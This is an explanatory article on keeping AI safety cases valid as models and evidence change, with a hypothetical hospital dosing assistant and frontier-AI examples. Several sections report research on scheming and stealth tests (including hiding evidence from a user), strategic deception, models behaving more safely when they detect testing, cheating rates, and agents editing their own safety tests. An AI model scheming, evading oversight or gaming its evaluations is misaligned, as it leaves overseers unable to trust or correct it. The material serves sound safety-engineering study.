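# Maintaining assurance arguments for AI systems as models and evidence change

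## What is an assurance argument, and what does it mean for one to break?

An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence meant to show that a system has a property people depend on. When that property is safety, engineers record the argument in a safety case, which also states the system and the use it covers. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted them after their own disasters. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goal, and the developer or operator must argue that the system meets it.

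Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have since written safety cases into their safety policies. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give a safety case four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope within which the argument holds. They also ask the reader to assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convincingly shows otherwise.

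AI systems make this hard because they change often. An aircraft engineer works from a fixed specification, and the justification stays largely the same until the next design change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and that many organisations build on a model that an outside supplier may update without notice. An argument that was sound at release can fail a few weeks later even though nobody has edited it.

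### A hospital assistant, version 1

A hypothetical hospital gives its staff an AI information assistant. The hospital claims that version 1 gives dangerous dosing advice in response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing questions. Its pharmacists asked the assistant 3,000 independent test questions and found no dangerous answers. A filter blocks any dose outside the range given in a drug list, and the assistant cannot write prescriptions. The pharmacists ran the test with the filter on, so their result applies to the whole configuration: the model version, surrounding software, instructions and permissions.

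The number 3,000 comes from a short calculation. If the assistant gave dangerous answers to exactly 1 question in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean answers in a row would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. A clean run therefore lets the hospital reject rates of 1 in 1,000 or more at the customary 95% confidence level. This requires at least 2,995 questions, so the test has only five to spare.

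The filter adds a separate reason to expect few dangerous answers, because it relies on a simple comparison and not on the model's judgement. The ban on prescribing means that a clinician reads the advice before any patient gets the drug. That is why the hospital can accept a limit of 1 in 1,000, although the ban doesn't make dangerous answers rarer.

### The parts of an argument and how engineers draw them

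A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something people observed or measured, such as the pharmacists' test report. The warrant is the stated reason why the evidence supports the claim, and readers overlook it most easily. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the warrant easier to see by separating a "measured claim", about what the evidence is, from a "useful claim", about what the evidence means. For the hospital, the measured claim is that 3,000 questions produced no dangerous answer, and the useful claim is that the rate of dangerous answers on the wards is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation above justifies moving from the measured claim to the useful claim only if the questions are independent of each other and resemble the ones staff really ask.

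Engineers usually draw an assurance argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE). The University of York developed GSN in the 1990s, and GSN's users maintain its definition in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The British firm Adelard developed CAE and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. The terms in the two notations correspond roughly as follows.

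| Part | In GSN | In CAE | In the hospital's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | Dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing questions |
| Warrant | Strategy, with an optional justification | Argument | A clean run of 3,000 would be unlikely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | The pharmacists' test report |
| Assumption | Assumption | Side claim, or a claim marked as an assumption | The drug list matches what the pharmacy stocks |
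| Context | Context | Text attached to the claim | Version 1, in this hospital, with this filter |
| Defeater | A goal or solution that challenges another part | Defeater, in recent versions | "The test had no questions about children" |

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds GSN and CAE similar, with GSN more focused on structure and CAE on the written justification. Both let an author leave out the warrant. The GSN standard describes documenting the reasoning step as useful, and Adelard lists the argument element as optional where the audience will understand the approach anyway. Rushby warns that different readers may then supply different reasons. The omission is worse for engineers who have to maintain the argument, because they cannot recheck a reason that nobody wrote down. The GSN standard also states that using GSN does not establish the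 truth of an argument.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a warrant or a piece of evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) borrows two types from philosophy. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or too poorly connected to justify the claim, such as the missing questions about children. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a ward log with 3 dangerous answers in every 1,000.

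The rules for tracking defeaters matter later, when the model or the evidence changes. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the diagram. Until somebody has investigated it, that part and every claim that rests on it, including the top claim, count as unsupported. If the investigation sustains the defeater, the engineers must change the argument and perhaps the system. If it refutes the defeater, they can keep the exchange as a note for the next reviewer with the same worry. They may also openly accept a doubt as a residual risk if it is small enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to frontier models, so the top claim stays unsupported until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

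### Four ways to break

Suppose the supplier replaces the model inside the hospital's assistant. The test report is as accurate as it ever was, but it describes version 1, and the wards now use version 2. The evidence no longer describes the system. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar case, in which engineers had checked their method of judging test results only against the previous version of a system. They ask how probable the evidence e would be if the claim c were true, and how probable if it were false, and compare the two with a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

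(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

A value near 1 means strong support, and zero means none. For version 1, the clean run has a probability of about 74% if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and 5% if it is 1 in 1,000, which gives a value of about 0.87. If the supplier had swapped in an unrelated model, the old clean run would be equally probable whether the new model was safe or dangerous, and the value would drop to zero. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own case, the requirements had changed only "a little", but the value was still zero because nobody could tell how the old check applied to the changed parts.

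The warrant can also fail while the evidence stays accurate and current. Say a new pharmacist discovers that the 3,000 questions were really 300 questions, each in ten wordings. The report is still true. But if the assistant treats all ten wordings alike, the test is worth about 300 independent questions, and an assistant that gives dangerous answers to 1 in 1,000 questions would pass it 74% of the time. The warrant fails here because of what people learned, even though the assistant hasn't changed. It can also fail after a revision, for instance if the new model can tell test questions from real ones and answers them differently. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions reviewers that it is easy to attack evidence that is valid in its own right when the fault lies in the inference from it.

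An assumption can become false because of a change outside the system. The filter depends on the assumption that the drug list matches the pharmacy's stock. If the pharmacy switches to a liquid five times as concentrated and nobody updates the list, the filter will pass a volume that was safe last month and is now a fivefold overdose, even though the model, filter and test report haven't changed. In GSN, an assumption covers the whole argument beneath the point where the author attaches it, so one false assumption can undermine much of the argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, in which authors write down the assumptions behind each defeater so that reviewers can reassess it when the context changes. Buhl and colleagues go further in a sketch of a frontier safety case, which allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and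 surrounding software and requires the developer to prepare a new case once that allowance is used up.

Finally, an argument can break because its claim no longer matches what people need. This is the least visible way to break, because every part of the argument may still be in order, and a maintainer who inspects only the test report and the filter would find nothing to repair. At 100 dosing questions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one dangerous answer every ten days. If staff start asking 5,000 a day, the same rate means five dangerous answers daily. Clinicians may also come to trust the assistant and stop reading its answers closely, which removes the reason for tolerating 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss this problem briefly in a footnote about the step that turns a loose aim such as "safe" into a precise claim. A doubt about that step arguably undermines everything below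 it, since the case may be establishing the wrong thing. Their tool nonetheless passes doubt only upward, and they concede that any rule here can be disputed.

### A broken argument is not yet an unsafe system

Bloomfield and colleagues write that when a defeater holds up, the case is unsound, whereas the system *may* be flawed or unsafe. Their method therefore distinguishes "unsupported" from "false". Version 2 of the hospital's assistant might give better advice than version 1 did, but the hospital doesn't yet have good grounds for believing so.

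An argument can also look complete while the system it covers is unsafe, which is the more dangerous case. Habli and colleagues cite the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost in Afghanistan in 2006. An official review afterwards highlighted how safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. A single dangerous answer does not show that the hospital's claim is false, though the pharmacists should certainly investigate it. If staff have asked 20,000 dosing questions, a rate just under the hospital's limit would still produce about 20 dangerous answers.

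The right response depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the hospital presumes a system unsafe until someone has argued that it is safe, a broken argument is reason enough to restrict version 2 or test it again. This will sometimes keep a better assistant off the wards, which gives engineers a motive to find out quickly which part of the argument broke and repair only that part.

### What a proof assistant does

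Mathematicians and software engineers face a stricter version of this problem when they write proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean. Engineers use proof assistants to prove that a program behaves correctly on every possible input, which no finite number of tests can show. When someone changes a definition, the assistant rechecks the proofs that depend on it and reports any that fail. Fixing these is called proof repair.

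A machine-checked proof involves a specification, a proof script and a kernel. The specification consists of the definitions and the theorem statement, which set out what the proof must establish. For the hospital's filter, it might be that any dose the filter lets through is within the listed range. The proof script is the set of instructions a person or an AI writes to build the proof, such as treating each drug separately and then applying an earlier result. The kernel is the small trusted program that checks every inference in the finished proof. It does not matter who wrote the script or how clumsy it is, because the kernel will reject a faulty proof. But the kernel does not check whether the specification is the one the hospital wanted. A filter that blocks every answer would satisfy this specification, and so would one that uses an outdated list.

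Assurance arguments have no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof. Rushby would like every reasoning step in an assurance argument to be deductive, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them and the only remaining doubt is about what the evidence shows about the world. Even then, the argument as a whole can only strongly suggest its conclusion. People have to judge the steps, so a supplier can break the argument by replacing the model without triggering an error message.

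### Do frontier-AI safety cases follow established practice?

Some safety engineers doubt that frontier developers are writing arguments anyone could maintain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the literature on frontier safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy. In aviation, it notes, an engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests before release are only one step. A traditional safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning and is based on hazard analysis. The paper adds that writers on frontier AI justify safety cases by their record in older industries, a justification that fails if developers adopt the name without the methods.

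Some parts of the critique are stronger than others. One complaint is that a published template supports the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two. According to Adelard's description, CAE allows this only where the approach is straightforward or familiar to the audience, which is hardly true of this claim. The critique's appeal to established practice is also weaker than it sounds, because both Buhl and colleagues and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that safety cases work, even in industries that have used them for decades. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has been open about the limits of safety cases for frontier AI. It wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the day, and that it would therefore work on sketches.

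The complaint about deployment seems to me the one that matters for maintenance, even though Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes an expiry date. If a developer writes a safety case to support one release decision and then files it away, nobody has the job of noticing when the supplier changes the model or the wards change how they use it.

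## What does a model revision change in the argument?

A model revision is any change to the model or its configuration after engineers have made the assurance argument. Engineers who monitor for revisions also need to know what each one puts in doubt. Replacing the model undermines most of the test evidence. Giving the model a new permission can remove the reason for accepting the risk, even if every test result still holds.

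### Kinds of change

The largest revision is a new set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It casts doubt on every claim based on a record of how the old model behaved, including the pharmacists' test report. The hospital's filter still works, but it guards against only one kind of mistake. If version 2 tends to recommend the wrong drug at a normal dose, which the filter doesn't catch, the claim about the filter is still true but supports the main claim less than before.

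Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, may have wider effects than it appears to. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that change over time, warns that fine-tuning for one task may alter what a model refuses to do elsewhere. Engineers who merge several adapters, which are small trained add-ons, may lose the safety properties they checked in each one separately. Training a model to unlearn a behaviour may only hide it until a user words the request differently. So if the hospital fine-tuned its assistant to write in the house style, the pharmacists would have to repeat the dosing test too.

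New instructions can change how an AI system behaves without changing the model's weights, and the model's version number may stay the same. For example, an instruction to keep answers short might lead the hospital's assistant to omit a warning about kidney disease. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that stored memory, workflows and rules for using tools can also alter behaviour while the weights stay fixed, and recommends testing the complete configuration. The paper adds that developers must test a new version independently of the scores they used to select it. If the hospital tried twenty sets of instructions and kept the one with the fewest dangerous answers, part of its good score would probably be due to luck.

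New tools and permissions can weaken claims about the consequences of a system's answers without affecting claims about the answers themselves. Suppose the hospital lets the assistant enter prescriptions itself. The assistant may still give dangerous advice to fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions, but a clinician no longer reads the advice before the patient gets the drug. An engineer who reran the 3,000 test questions would get another clean result and miss the problem.

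An unannounced supplier update could involve any of these changes. It first casts doubt on the claim that the assistant on the wards is the one the pharmacists tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for judging how much suppliers disclose, such as whether outsiders can match the deployed model to a published safety evaluation, and whether the supplier repeats that evaluation after an update. Customers can also keep their own records. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) could compare model versions because each conversation's record included the version that served it. Even so, the comparison was limited to the 14,420 of 15,555 health conversations that were each served by exactly one major model.

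A customer can look for silent changes by sending the same stored requests to the system before and after a suspected update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of the difference:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here x is a request, and g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the types of outcome it gets from the old and new versions, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If 30 of 1,000 stored questions get a different type of outcome, D is about 3% and the pharmacists can inspect those 30. Some of the changes may be improvements. *RADE* acknowledges that D misses changes in the content of an answer. If version 1 recommended 5 mg and version 2 recommends 50 mg, both gave an answer, so D does not count the change.

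New evidence can also break the argument, as the pharmacists' reworded questions did. If a researcher published a phrasing that makes the model ignore a patient's age, every hospital using the model would have to reconsider its claim. A newly discovered flaw may have affected every answer since the model's release, whereas a bad update affects only the answers given after it.

### Inability, safeguards and aims

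Developers of frontier models use three main kinds of safety argument, and model revisions affect them differently. In an inability argument, developers claim that the model could not cause a given harm even if it tried. In a control argument, they claim that safeguards would prevent the harm. In an alignment argument, they claim that the model's aims would not lead it to try.

The best-known inability case comes from Google DeepMind and concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that the developers do not endorse. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth here means evading oversight as well as the most skilled humans can, and situational awareness means a basic awareness of its situation as a deployed system. Showing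 that a model lacks either ability is therefore enough to make the inability case.

Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, took five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness. In one stealth test, an assistant had to make its user miss a meeting and then hide the evidence. In one awareness test, an agent had to notice that a settings file was cutting its answers short, and edit the file. No model passed more than 2 of the 5 stealth tests or 3 of the 11 awareness tests.

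Phuong and colleagues also allowed for revisions in advance. They consider the case valid for the tested model and its "immediate successors" as long as the model passes fewer than 4 of the stealth tests or fewer than 9 of the awareness tests, though they concede that the exact pass marks are somewhat arbitrary. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, a successor, passed 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 awareness tests, well within the limits. For the final version, DeepMind relied on general capability tests that showed no material change.

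An inability argument tends to weaken as models improve. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, note that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful. Developers are therefore working to create abilities that the argument requires the model to lack. A control argument can still hold as models improve, but only if the safeguards still work against a more capable model.

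Alignment arguments depend less on a model's abilities, but their evidence is harder to trust. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor was set to attack the model. Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. They sometimes recognised that they were in a test, which typically made them behave more safely, so the measured rates may understate misbehaviour in real use.

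| Revision | Inability argument | Control argument | Alignment argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable weights | The model may have gained the missing ability | Safeguards face a more capable opponent | Tests of the old model's aims may no longer apply |
| Fine-tuning | Training may add or restore an ability | The model may fail in ways the safeguards do not look for | Training may shift the model's aims |
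| New instructions | Better prompting may bring out an ability that the tests missed | The model may produce outputs that the safeguards handle badly | Instructions may set goals that the tests did not cover |
| New tools or permissions | A tool may supply the missing ability | The model may reach systems that no safeguard covers | The model may have opportunities that the tests did not include |

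A revision can also change which kind of argument the assurance case relies on. External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. If a later version passed the tests of those abilities, the finding about deception would matter much more. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats inability as enough reason to accept the risk until a model exceeds a set level of stealth and situational awareness, after which the company has to assess its safeguards and the model's propensities.

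### How much behaviour changes between versions

A newer model can misbehave more often than the one it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models, each pair from one product family, on the same 40 scenarios. A panel of four judges assessed the results. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five pairs and rose in four. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20, and GPT's rose by 14.9 percentage points. These were the only two changes in rate that were clearly larger than sampling noise. Three other pairs showed a clear fall in the severity of the harm. With only 40 scenarios, the study could easily have missed modest changes, so the remaining pairs are weak evidence of stability.

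A trend across many model versions can mislead. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured cheating in 44 model versions, all tested at about the same time. Within product families, the odds of cheating fell by 71% per year of release date (odds ratio 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.72). But among the 28 versions released before July 2026, the odds nearly tripled per year, so the overall decline comes from the 16 later versions. An engineer who checked the trend in June would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who checked in November. The researchers chose the July cutoff after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on later releases.

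*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar problem when it measured the gap between AI-written code that works and code that is also secure. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap narrowed between the first and newest versions but widened in the middle. The widening appeared when the researchers allowed 50 attempts per task, but not when they allowed one. The long-run improvement would have been of little use to a customer who adopted the middle version.

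These studies compare whole releases, so they cannot show which part of the retraining caused a change. They also measured rule-breaking and insecure code, whereas the hospital is concerned with doses. They still give enough evidence to reject the assumption that a model's test results apply to its successor, though how much weight the old results should keep is a separate, statistical question.

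### Three assumptions that AI weakens

Traditional safety practice copes with revisions partly because it can assume a stable artefact. Lee and colleagues note, for example, that engineers freeze aircraft software after certification. Some AI customers can ask the supplier to keep serving one fixed version, but this works only until the supplier retires it. *Silent Updates* therefore asks how much notice suppliers give, and whether customers can use the old and new versions side by side during the changeover. A hospital with access to both could at least run its test on each.

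Traditional practice also assumes that evidence stays comparable over time. If engineers load-test a steel beam in the same way two years running, they can compare the results. For AI, the tests change along with the models. In its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro more attempts, higher step limits and more tools than it had given earlier models, and acknowledged that the results are therefore not strictly comparable. It considered measuring the newest model accurately more important than keeping the tests constant. That makes sense for an inability argument, which depends on what the model can do now. But an engineer who wants to know what the revision changed cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the new model or the new test.

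Documentation can also make it unclear which model the evidence covers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach and known limitations, though it also reports some new safety results. Referring back avoids repetition, but a list of limitations compiled for the older model will not include any weakness that is new in the later one.

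The third assumption is that people run the change process. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that security work has always relied on humans analysing software that plays no part in the analysis. AI agents now write code, write its tests and explain why it is safe. They do this faster than reviewers can read, and their explanations may sound convincing without reflecting how they reached the result. It can also be hard to establish who made a change if a person requested it, a model wrote it and an automated pipeline installed it. The system may also change while people are still analysing it.

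Dykstra argues that an agent's approval of a change makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility, whereas an employer can question and discipline a colleague who approves a bad change. This is a reply to the objection that organisations have always delegated work that nobody fully understood. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often delegating approval to agents goes wrong. But the concern applies directly to assurance arguments, because an agent that can edit the tests can alter the evidence for its own safety.

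### RobotCorp's claim for three months

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of how an argument might allow for revisions from the start. In the example, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four people, playing safety experts and decision-makers, developed the safety case over twelve weeks.

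The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The team allotted half of the permitted risk, 1 in 20,000, to human malice. It split the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. The three parts add up to the limit:

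1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

The sum shows how the parts combine, but not that 1 in 10,000 is the right limit. Barrett and colleagues list the missing derivation of that figure among their open defeaters.

The claim covers the agent "and any updates to it", even though the supplier might release a new model next week. To make this workable, the team defined the configuration as the model version, the scaffold (the software around the model) and the set of permissions, and attached a condition to the claim. After a change to any of the three, the agent may propose changes to the code but may not merge them into the product until it has passed revalidation. RobotCorp must therefore keep the claim up to date throughout the three months, but doesn't have to assume that the agent will stay the same.

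This rule reduces how much depends on an exposed claim. RobotCorp does not need to know whether the updated agent is more dangerous, because the agent temporarily loses the power to alter the product. This lowers productivity, and the loss could be considerable if the supplier updates often. The rule also works only if RobotCorp finds out about the update, and a silent one might leave the agent's merge rights in place. It does not help with code already in customers' robots, a limit that Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. They would have a confirmed case of scheming trigger an audit of shipped products.

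### Why DeepMind's case did not transfer

The RobotCorp team first considered using DeepMind's inability case as a ready-made part of its own, but DeepMind's claim was limited to deployment inside Google, where the company could assume its own oversight of the model. RobotCorp would get the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's "inability" case was arguably a control case, since it depended on what the surrounding organisation would catch.

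The two companies also meant different things by harm. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so the external reviewers supplied a definition that included any single incident costing more than $1 billion. Under that definition, an accident that cost $500 million would falsify RobotCorp's claim but not DeepMind's.

Finally, the case contained unresolved defeaters. The six external reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the review, could not tell whether "AI model" included the scaffold, memory and tools, and therefore which revisions would matter. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real deployment. They also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security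 firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and its release required no stealth. The example shows how much damage one accepted change can do, although a deliberately harmful change might be harder to get accepted.

Some of this criticism is harsher than DeepMind's paper deserves. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, though they admitted they did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. They also asked for a statement of what behaviour would invalidate the case, which the pass marks in Phuong and colleagues partly provide. But a pass mark takes effect only when somebody reruns the tests. The review and the RobotCorp trial share two authors, Barrett and Bloomfield, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

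### The withdrawn warrant

RobotCorp's early drafts took from DeepMind's case the warrant that oversight works as well on an AI as on human employees. Nobody had shown the warrant to be false, but the team withdrew it because it didn't specify a quantity, so no measurement could count for or against it. Barrett and colleagues left it in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers can see what changed and why.

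RobotCorp replaces the analogy between AI systems and employees with a claim it can test. The claim requires the company's checks to catch at least a proportion E of the harmful code changes that testers plant, with few enough false alarms for developers to tolerate. It also states how skilled an attacker the testers should imitate. After a model revision, RobotCorp can plant a new batch of harmful changes and measure again, which it could not do with the analogy.

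The substitution also removed four of the ten defeaters recorded against the oversight argument. All four were objections to the claim that a human reviewer can outperform the agent, which the new argument does not rely on. This progress is limited, because the team has not yet set a value for E or gathered any evidence. The team had given up on justifying deployment for the time being, and the case now supports a decision about whether RobotCorp should pay to develop the safeguards and the evidence. The trial shows how to write an argument that anticipates revisions, but does not establish whether the argument would hold up in a real company.

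### Component safety cases

In other industries, the standard way for a supplier to support its customers' arguments is a component safety case, which covers a part the customer will build into a larger system and states the conditions under which its claims hold. Standards for industrial electronics, cars and railways provide for such conditions. If the hospital's supplier followed this practice, it might state that its claim about medical advice holds for one named model version, for questions in English, and only when a clinician reads every answer. The hospital could then see at once that letting the assistant prescribe would break a condition.

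Barrett and colleagues recommend that frontier developers provide such cases for their models, along with a description of known failure modes and test results that apply to an identified configuration. An inability case that assumed nothing about oversight would be the most useful kind for a customer, because it would hold wherever the customer installed the model. They expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. An alignment case could serve the same purpose, but they know of none. Each customer must therefore write its own control argument and, after every update, work out which parts of it the supplier's changes affect.

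## How do safety engineers trace a change through an argument?

Safety engineers use change impact analysis to work out which parts of an argument a change may have undermined. In 1999, Kelly and McDermid set out a procedure for it in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, and many later methods build on that procedure. They had talked to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce and found that standards required people to keep safety cases up to date but offered little advice on how to do it.

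### The five steps

The procedure has a damage phase, in which engineers find out what a change has affected, and a recovery phase, in which they repair it.

The first step is to recognise a change that could invalidate the argument, such as a new regulation or a component that fails more often than predicted. Changes in people's behaviour are easy to miss. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns British train drivers when they pass a signal at danger. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The equipment hasn't changed, but an argument that assumes drivers respond to the buzzer no longer holds.

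Second, the engineers find the part of the GSN diagram that the change directly challenges and put a cross on it. That part is always a requirement, a piece of evidence or a piece of context, because the argument takes these as given. Third, they follow the effects through the diagram using two rules.

| If a change challenges... | engineers must also question... |
|---|---|
| a goal, strategy or solution | the parts it supports, the parts that support it, and its link to its context |
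| a context statement, assumption or justification | every part it is attached to and everything beneath those parts, applying the first rule to each |

The rules identify potential impact, meaning parts of the argument that the change might have undermined. They are deliberately conservative, and applying them mechanically could flag most of the diagram. The engineer therefore inspects each flagged part, decides whether the change actually affects it, and traces the change further only where it does. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason for every "no impact" decision, since a wrong one can leave the rest of the damage undetected.

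The fourth step is to choose a repair. The engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or look for more evidence. Any of these may damage another part of the argument, so they have to trace the repair's effects just as they traced those of the original change. The fifth step is to carry out the repair. They start with the highest claim affected, decide whether it needs rewording, and work down to the evidence, which is the opposite of the direction in which the damage spread.

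Kelly and McDermid illustrate this with a nuclear reactor's control system, which must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing took 2.4 seconds. Then someone finds a flaw in the analysis tool. The engineers cross out the analysis results and question the 2.7-second claim, but the tests still support the 5-second claim. They could accept the weaker argument, or postpone the repair and combine it with others. Rerunning the analysis on a corrected tool is probably the best option. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, they would reword the lower claim and leave the 5-second claim unchanged.

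The example shows two ways to make an argument withstand change. One is a safety margin, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone. The other is diverse evidence, so that if one source is faulty, another still supports the argument. But the reactor's remaining evidence is weaker than it looks, because tests show only the slowest response observed so far, and the analysis was meant to cover responses that nobody had observed.

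### Version 1.1 of the hospital assistant

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's assistant releases version 1.1 and says that the only change is in how it phrases doses. Version 1.1 writes "two 250 mg tablets" where version 1 wrote "500 mg". The release directly challenges the context statement that limits the argument to version 1. That statement applies to the whole argument, so the engineers have to inspect all of it.

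| Part of the argument | Result of inspection |
|---|---|
| Context: version 1, in this hospital, with this filter | Directly challenged; change to version 1.1 |
| Main claim: dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing questions | Unsupported until the parts below are repaired |
| Warrant: a clean run of 3,000 would be unlikely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Cleared; the arithmetic does not depend on the model |
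| Evidence: the pharmacists' test report | Needs new evidence; it describes version 1 |
| Claim: the filter blocks doses outside the listed range | Needs new evidence; the filter may misread the new phrasing |
| Assumption: the drug list matches the pharmacy's stock | Cleared; the update does not affect the stock |
| Justification for the limit: the assistant cannot prescribe, so a clinician reads its advice | Cleared, after a check that the permissions are the same |

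The filter is the urgent problem, even though its code hasn't changed. It finds the number in front of "mg" and compares it with the drug list. If the largest safe dose is 500 mg and version 1.1 recommends four 250 mg tablets, the filter checks "250" and lets through twice the safe dose.

The hospital could weaken its main claim, but nothing on the wards has made a higher risk acceptable. It could restrict the context by not using version 1.1 for dosing questions for now. To restore the full claim, it has to fix the filter, test the filter on the new phrasing and then repeat the 3,000 questions, in that order. The pharmacists test the assistant with the filter on, so fixing the filter after the repeat run would put their new report out of date. If the repeat run produced one dangerous answer, the hospital could claim only a rate below about 1 in 630 at the same confidence level, unless it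 asked more questions.

The argument also has neither of the protections in the reactor example. The clean run had almost no margin, with only five questions to spare. The filter was part of what the pharmacists tested, so the filter and the test are not independent reasons for confidence, and a fault in the filter damages both.

### Linking evidence to the design

Engineers can automate part of the search for outdated evidence. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon propose attaching to each piece of evidence a manifest that lists its inputs and their versions. A program then flags the evidence if any input now has a higher version number. Programmers have long used a similar tool, make, to rebuild only the files whose sources have changed.

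For the hospital's test report, the manifest would list the model, the filter, the drug list and the question set. If it also recorded what went into each of those inputs, the program could follow indirect dependencies too. Lee and colleagues recommend something similar for AI systems, with timestamps on all evidence and automatic links to earlier versions.

With a manifest, the hospital would have seen at once that its test report was out of date. The manifest would not have flagged the filter's own test report unless somebody had listed the assistant's phrasing as an input. It also relies on version numbers, so the hospital would miss a silent update from the supplier. Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented or tried their checks when they proposed them.

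### How much change an argument can absorb

A version number shows that something changed, but not whether the change was large enough to matter. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, address this with fault trees, which are diagrams of how individual failures combine to cause a dangerous one. For each individual failure, they calculate how far its probability p could rise before the whole system missed its target. If that limit is p_max, the sensitivity measure is:

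(p_max − p) / p

A low value means that a part can tolerate little change. In one example, a hypothetical aircraft must lose its computerised braking commands on fewer than 3.3 in 100,000 flights. A false alarm from one monitor is enough to cause this loss, so the probability of a false alarm can rise by only about 39 times its current value. The failure probability of the electronics in one of the two control channels can rise by 965 times, because the other channel, or the switch between them, would also have to fail.

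Jaradat and colleagues turn each limit into a contract that records what the engineers may assume and what follows from those assumptions. If a change keeps the failure probability within the limit, the engineers update the number and don't change the rest of the argument. The contract holds only if just one failure has become more likely, failures are still independent, and the logic of the fault tree is the same.

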